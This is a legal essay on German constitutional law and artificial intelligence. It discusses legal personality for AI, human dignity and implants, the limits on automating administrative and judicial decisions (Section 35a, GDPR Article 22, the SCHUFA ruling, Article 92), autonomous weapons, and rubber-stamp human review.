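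Auer's other arguments are more technical. Product liability applies to manufacturers whatever their legal form, and being liable does not turn them into new legal persons. The law on representatives holds people liable when they exceed their authority, because the threat of a financial loss influences how people behave. It does not influence software, so it makes more sense to program software to stay within its authority from the start. Auer also points out that private law leaves many accidental losses with the people who suffer them, so a gap in liability is not in itself unacceptable. Where courts want to close such a gap, they can raise the standard of care for operators or shift the burden of proof.

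She also objects to the idea that a system would become legally autonomous once it reached a certain level of intelligence. In private law, autonomy is the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly through law, for example by making a binding contract, and making unpredictable decisions is not enough. She adds that only human beings have human dignity.

Auer criticizes Teubner, not Kersten, and Teubner doesn't ascribe dignity to software either. Rossipaul reports that Teubner even rejects fundamental rights for software, because artificial agents have so far mostly served others. Kersten therefore goes further than Teubner on rights. This also makes him vulnerable to Auer's argument that a status granted because it is useful loses its justification once ordinary liability rules work just as well. For contracts and damages, Auer has the better case, at least as long as the machine has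 a solvent operator.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Hawighorst (2026), in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, has no doubt that AI systems are legal objects under current law, even though the European Parliament proposed in 2017 to create the status of an electronic person for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. She treats legal personality as something the legislature confers, and limits the candidates to autonomous systems that deal directly with people. Under her model, which includes a register, a human representative and assets from which to pay damages, an electronic person would be more like a company than a human being. She sees no need for protective rights based on morality, such as protection from suffering, and discusses a machine's own dignity as a separate question.

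### Two accounts of dignity and the machines of 2026

On the species account, no AI system has dignity. The answer is less simple if dignity depends on reason. As of late 2026, the leading systems solve problems that most experts cannot and work for long periods without supervision, so an account that required only intelligence would have to include them. Kant also required the capacity to recognise a moral law and bind oneself to it. Giving good moral reasons does not prove that a system has this capacity, and tests of its output do not settle the question.

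Neuhöfer describes dignity in its specifically legal sense as a claim to inclusion "(only) for humans". He works out what this means for weak AI, which is limited to particular tasks, and discusses machine dignity for a future strong AI under a heading that ends in a question mark. His example of a language model was GPT-3, released in 2020. Today's systems are much harder to describe as limited to particular tasks, so the strong AI he placed in the future is closer than it was.

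Kersten objects to assigned genomes because they deny a person's status as a subject. In his view, a clone still has full dignity, and the person who made the clone has violated it. By analogy, a machine would not be excluded from dignity just because its developers chose its design and trained it for their purposes. If it really were a subject, building it for other people's use might wrong it. Kersten does not draw this conclusion, and the wording of Article 1(1) means he does not have to.

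### When does a device belong to the person?

Nobody doubts that an enhanced human being has dignity, but it is unclear how far her person extends. The simplest boundary is the skin, so that an implant is part of the person and anything removed from the body becomes a thing. Maatz shows that this rule can have odd results. On a strict reading, destroying an organ that surgeons have removed for a few minutes to repair counts as damage to property.

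The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, abandoned the strict reading in 1993. A man sued after a clinic destroyed his frozen sperm, and the court awarded him 25,000 marks for bodily injury. It reasoned that parts removed from the body still form a "functional unit" with it if the person wants to reunite them later to preserve a bodily function. It extended this protection to the sperm, although he never intended to return it to his own body. Most legal writers reject the decision. The legal scholar Malte Gruber criticises its reliance on the individual's will, because other people must also be able to recognise what counts as a bodily function.

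Maatz combines this judgment with the one on secret computer searches. If a phone preserves its owner's memories and inner life, the owner and phone may form a functional unit too, and hacking the phone could entitle the owner to compensation for non-material harm. The protection would exist for the human being's sake and give the phone no rights of its own. Similarly, Maatz holds that a digital twin, a computer model of a patient's body that doctors update with live data, represents the patient but cannot replace her.

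This goes further than Kersten. His distinction between instrumental and symbiotic relations requires some machines to remain outside the person, and a phone is an instrument in his sense even when it holds intimate data. Keeping the distinction benefits dignity, because if everything a person relies on counted as part of her, damaging her laptop would engage Article 1(1), and Dreier's complaint about trivial dignity claims would apply. The right that the Court created in 2008 already protects the phone's owner, and parliament can limit that right for good reasons.

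Under a workable test, a device would count as part of the person if it performs a function of the body or mind, does so continuously, and others can recognise this. A pacemaker clearly qualifies, while a fitness watch does not. A removable prosthetic leg qualifies even when it is off at night, because its owner will put it on again in the morning. But not every interference with such a device violates dignity. Article 2(2) protects the body in general, and parliament can limit that right by statute.

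### Chosen, imposed and inherited enhancements

An adult who chooses to have a memory-improving chip implanted remains human, so she keeps her dignity on the species account. An account based on reason gives no ground for taking it away either. That account might even suggest that she has more dignity than her neighbours, but the Constitutional Court's order on *The Evil Dead* rules out any such ranking. Kersten's "consistency of the human" also suggests that the chip becomes part of a person whose status does not change.

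Kersten's reasons against cloning do not apply to her decision, because nobody else has fixed her starting point. He calls it highly contested in constitutional law whether the state may protect people from themselves, and he raises the question about machines designed to win their users' emotional trust. His proposal for the elderly residents could be extended to give her a choice of several devices, including one that does not send information to its manufacturer. He also wants lawyers to assess new technology with an open image of the human being, and agrees that human nature has no fixed relation to technology. These positions would be hard to reconcile with a general ban on enhancement.

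If the state forced a person to have a chip implanted that dampened her anger or directed her attention, it would interfere with her ability to decide, which the microcensus questions did not do. Under Kersten's object/subject formula, the state would be denying that she is a subject, even if it meant well and the chip made her happier. A compulsory chip that only stored her blood group would seriously interfere with her body, but it is doubtful whether it would violate her dignity.

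Article 1(1) does not bind employers as it binds the state, but the state must also protect dignity against private parties. Kersten demands that the right of personality protect workers from being worn down, mentally or physically, by cooperating smoothly with robots. That applies even more to a device inside the body. A warehouse worker may sign a consent form for an implant that guides his movements, but if he would otherwise lose his job, he is not as free to refuse as the taxi driver was to refuse the passenger. Much depends on whether he can refuse the implant, switch it off after work and have it removed when he leaves the job.

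Kersten's reasons apply most directly when parents choose a trait for a future child, because other people then decide what would otherwise be left to genetic chance. The parents would have acted wrongly, but the child would have the same dignity as anyone else. Unlike the warehouse worker, the child can never give the enhancement back.

The difference between a gene and a device is smaller if parents have a chip implanted in an infant, because they again decide for someone who cannot agree. But a surgeon could remove the chip if the child later objects, which would weaken Habermas's concern about people who cannot reject what others have chosen for them. That concern would regain much of its force if the brain had developed around the chip, since someone who has never thought without it could hardly treat its removal as a free choice.

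## Which state decisions must remain with human beings?

The state can also give a machine power over people without implanting anything, by letting software decide what they owe or whether they go to prison. There is little evidence of Kersten's own view on this. In 2015 he distinguished three relations between people and machines, but these do not establish which decisions a tax office may automate.

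Two of Kersten's works on the digital state deal with swarms, groups that form and act through digital networks. In *Schwarmdemokratie* (2017), he argues that the liberal state must use the democratic potential of swarms to keep in touch with society, but also protect parliament and the free mandate, under which members answer only to their conscience, from their attacks. A member who let a program cast her votes would presumably give up that mandate, though this is an inference from Kersten's position. His essay *Leviathan und Hive* contrasts swarm intelligence with the state's legal order. Both works bear more on how citizens influence the state than on whether software may apply the law to them.

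The 2018 review of the book on vanishing controls comes closer to answering this question. Kersten asks whether, when and how far interfaces may disappear, and where they have to reappear so that users keep their autonomy and responsibility. For self-driving cars, he wants interface design to help divide responsibility among developers, manufacturers, owners, users, parliament and the road authorities, but he states no rule for public authorities.

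Kersten's object/subject formula, a test of whether treatment denies that somebody is a subject, suggests a rule. The state could automate a decision as long as the person concerned can still influence it and an official answers for it. Where a statute completely determines the result, it would be enough that the person can reach an official if something goes wrong. This rule is an inference from Kersten's reading of Article 1(1) of the Basic Law. More precise limits come from other articles, statutes and the courts.

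### From traffic lights to tax bills

In Germany, a red traffic light is legally an administrative act, a binding order from a public authority, so Germans have obeyed machines with official authority since the 1950s. In *Rechtsmaschinen und Menschenrecht*, a speech she gave as a judge of the Constitutional Court, Britz (2019) recalls that lawyers once debated at length whether requiring people to obey a traffic light violated human dignity. Some objected that unconditional obedience to a robot gives a thing power over people. Others replied that human beings had programmed the light completely, so drivers were still obeying a human will.

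Critics also complained that a traffic light runs through its sequence whatever happens at the junction, while a police officer can adapt at once. Britz thinks the gain in road safety evidently outweighed this problem. But nobody may weigh dignity against road safety, so the traffic light is lawful only if waiting at it does not violate dignity. The complaint about rigidity concerns wrong results in individual cases, which the law can deal with in other ways.

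Tax law already allows tax offices to assess tax entirely by computer, without an official checking how the program applied the law. To avoid paying too much, a taxpayer who thinks her case is unusual can explain why in a designated field of the return, and an official must then deal with it. Separate risk-management software picks out suspicious returns for officials to examine, which protects the public from taxpayers paying too little.

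### Dignity, democracy and the judge

Britz reports that lawyers today hardly see full automation as a dignity problem. This fits the Constitutional Court's test, since a correct tax bill does not deny that the taxpayer is a subject. In *Algorithmische Differenzierung und Diskriminierung aus Sicht der Menschenwürde*, Orwat cites the constitutional lawyer Wolfram Höfling, who refines the test by asking whether safeguards still secure people's status as subjects when they are in a subordinate or dependent position. Dignity therefore rules out processes that leave people with no say in something vital to them. Orwat's examples include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income data to demand money back from welfare recipients. People who depend on benefits cannot get them elsewhere, and an automated accusation can humiliate them.

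Under Article 20(2), all state authority derives from the people. They elect a parliament, which passes statutes and controls the government, which in turn instructs the officials who decide individual cases. Britz takes seriously the objection that this chain breaks if a machine decides the case. She answers as lawyers did for the traffic light. If people have completely programmed how the software decides each case, the decision remains theirs and the authority can be held to it. A learning system that changes its own decision rules does not meet this condition, so in her view it may sort cases and prepare them for officials but may not make the final decision.

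The argument is older than learning systems. According to Guckelberger's *E-Government*, Karl Zeidler divided automated decisions into a legal and a technical component in 1959 and called the technical part an administrative "fabrication". Hans Peter Bull and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann attributed the whole decision to the authority because of the programming that preceded it. Their view works well for a program that adds up income and deductions, but less well for a language model, because nobody wrote down how the model will decide a given case, even if it no longer changes after training.

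Current language models can read a taxpayer's explanation and respond to unusual circumstances, which largely answers the old complaint that machines are too rigid. But they can do this because they don't follow a complete set of rules, and Britz's argument from democracy requires that they do. One could reply that officials don't follow a complete set of rules either, but officials are bound by instructions, and a superior can ask them for their reasons and discipline them.

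Article 92 entrusts judicial power to judges, which excludes other people as well as machines. Tax offices once had the power to impose criminal penalties for tax offences. In 1967 the Constitutional Court held that this violated Article 92, although the officials were human, legally trained and part of the democratic chain. A sentencing program would violate it for the same reason, even if it were accurate. Guckelberger adds that Articles 97 (judicial independence), 101 (the right to one's lawful judge) and 103 (the right to a hearing) limit automation more tightly in the courts than in the administration.

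### Statutes and the rulings of 2023

Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act limits the general administration more strictly than the constitution does. An authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the statute lets it choose what to do, such as whether to close an unsafe restaurant or order repairs. It has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its evaluation, as with oral exam grades.

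Britz describes Section 35a as a model that does not apply directly, since it does not itself authorise any automated decision. Tax and social security offices work under separate rules. Parliament could also pass a special statute that automates discretionary decisions, because Section 35a is ordinary law. Limits on that automation would then have to come from the constitution. Mund's *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung* proposes a stronger safeguard, a right to a human decision derived from the Basic Law. Some administrative decisions would then stay with people or at least remain open to human review.

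Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person has explicitly consented, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. German tax law can rely on the exception for national law. A separate EU directive applies to the police and criminal prosecutors.

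The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 by leaving the loan decision to the bank, and the customer could have learned little from the bank because it did not know how the score was calculated.

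In February 2023 the German Constitutional Court ruled on police software in Hesse and Hamburg that searches and connects existing data. It objected to the statutes because they allowed such analysis without a sufficiently specific threshold. It based the ruling on informational self-determination, not on dignity alone, so the police can use the software under stricter rules. According to Orwat, the Court reasoned that such analysis can produce new knowledge about a person from data the police already hold. The Court also wanted the algorithms to be traceable, so that individuals and supervisory bodies can find and correct errors. It saw a particular danger that the state could lose control over learning systems, which can depart from their original human programming.

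The police ruling concerned suspicion, and officers still decided whom to stop or search. The ruling applied to a stage that Section 35a does not cover, because a search that puts someone on a list can affect them long before any authority issues an administrative act.

### A tax assessment and a criminal sentence

An employee, for example, declares her wages and the distance to her office. The law sets the deduction per kilometre and the tax rate, so two careful officials should arrive at the same figure as the program. If the program gets the distance wrong, she can object free of charge within a month, and the tax office must re-examine the case. No learning system is involved and nobody judges her character. The assessment is compatible with dignity, Article 20(2) and Article 92.

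Suppose the same woman is on trial for stealing from her employer. The Criminal Code provides for a fine or up to five years in prison, and the court has to choose within that range according to her guilt. It considers why she did it, how she has lived and whether she has tried to repair the damage. The Constitutional Court bases the principle of no punishment without guilt partly on human dignity. By sentencing her, the court blames her for what she did, which only makes sense if it treats her as someone who could have acted otherwise.

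German procedure also gives the defendant the last word before the judges deliberate. A program could process a transcript of her speech and change its proposal accordingly. It is doubtful whether this would be a hearing under Article 103, but even if it were, Article 92 would still require a judge to pass sentence. The dignity argument is less certain because it has to show that blame must come from another person, which Kersten's formula does not establish by itself.

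Some court orders require less attention. German courts process applications for payment orders by machine, because nobody examines at this stage whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects, the claim can go before a judge.

### Decisions over life

Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to order the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane if this was the only way to stop the hijackers from using it to kill people. LMU München's *Prof. Dr. jur. Jens Kersten* lists a 2005 article in which Kersten treated the killing of uninvolved people as the provision's basic constitutional conflict. In February 2006 the Constitutional Court declared the provision void, partly because it violated the right to life in conjunction with dignity. The state would have used the deaths of passengers and crew as a means of saving others. The Court did not accept the arguments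 that they would die soon anyway or that they had consented to the risk by boarding.

The Court saw no violation of dignity if the attackers were the only people on board. They had created the danger and could end it, so shooting at them held them responsible for their own actions. This is the clearest example of what "subject" means in the case law, because the state, by firing the same missile, can treat one person as responsible and another as a mere means.

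This reasoning applies no matter who gives the order. A minister may not have innocent passengers shot down, and so may not install a program that would do it. The same applies to a rule written in advance that sacrifices a few uninvolved people to save a larger number. Under the judgment, a lethal decision is not permissible merely because a human makes it. Article 102 of the Basic Law, on which Kersten has written a commentary, likewise abolishes the death penalty whether a judge or a computer would impose it.

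Autonomous weapons raise a different problem, because they may select people whom soldiers would be allowed to kill. In his review, Kersten endorses an argument by Michael Andreas as far-sighted. Andreas argues that people use robots for purposes, such as acts of war, that they no longer trust themselves to pursue ethically, and then discuss only the robots' efficiency instead of questioning the purpose. He adds that people accept decisions by machines that look or sound human, even when they are unsure themselves what would be right. His argument criticises how people avoid responsibility, but it does not establish a legal ban.

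Opponents of such weapons go further and argue that a machine reduces its target to sensor data, so nobody has decided to kill this particular person. Defenders can answer that nobody decides whom a landmine kills either, and that artillery crews often don't see whom they hit. If a machine distinguished civilians from soldiers more reliably, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. The defenders are right that human control does not make a killing respectful. But their comparison is weaker for a weapon that searches a town for people who match a profile than for one that intercepts missiles at sea. The profile can be wrong about a person, who then has no chance to surrender or explain. The 2006 judgment does not settle this dispute because it concerned a peacetime emergency.

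### Consistency, and the official who only signs

Britz mentions the hope that automation will make administrative decisions more lawful by removing human error, and less discriminatory because officials cannot easily put aside their prejudices. The courts also have practical reasons to want help. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, open criminal proceedings in Germany rose by almost 30 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while many judges and prosecutors will soon retire. Fairness is another reason, since two people who commit the same theft should not receive very different sentences because one judge is stricter or more tired.

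Orwat replies that a prejudiced official treats the people in one office unfairly, while a single system can repeat the same error across many authorities. Even a low error rate can then amount to systematic discrimination. Statistical systems also assign people to groups and predict their behaviour from how those groups behaved in the past, without examining the individual. The past data may be biased as well. If the police have checked a minority more often, they will have found more offences among its members, and the software will direct the police to that minority again.

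This does not show that officials do better, because they generalise too. A central system at least makes it possible to test thousands of decisions and correct an error for everyone at once. The consistency argument is convincing for tax assessments. For sentencing, it supports giving judges a database of comparable cases, which would reduce arbitrary differences while leaving the judgment to them. It cannot justify replacing judges, because Article 92 applies regardless of whether they make more mistakes than the system.

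Having a person approve whatever the system proposes does not satisfy Article 22 if the approval is a formality, and the SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to present an automated decision as a human one. Britz's argument leads to the same result for Article 20(2). She allows learning systems to prepare decisions because an official makes the final decision, and that justification fails if the official merely signs off on the system's proposal. Judges have to form their own conviction from the trial, so a judge who copies the software's sentence without examining it has not exercised judicial power.

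Even conscientious reviewers face what Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock call the automation paradox in a 2020 publication by Berlin's academy of sciences (BBAW). Organisations automate a task because they consider machines superior, yet expect people to step in when the machine fails. The better the machine works, the less practice those people get. An official who signs off on a machine's proposal must therefore see the relevant facts and the reasons for the proposal, have the time and skill to examine them, and be free to reject it without having to justify a rejection more than an approval. An official who has to clear 300 benefit cuts a day and sees only a score meets none of these conditions.
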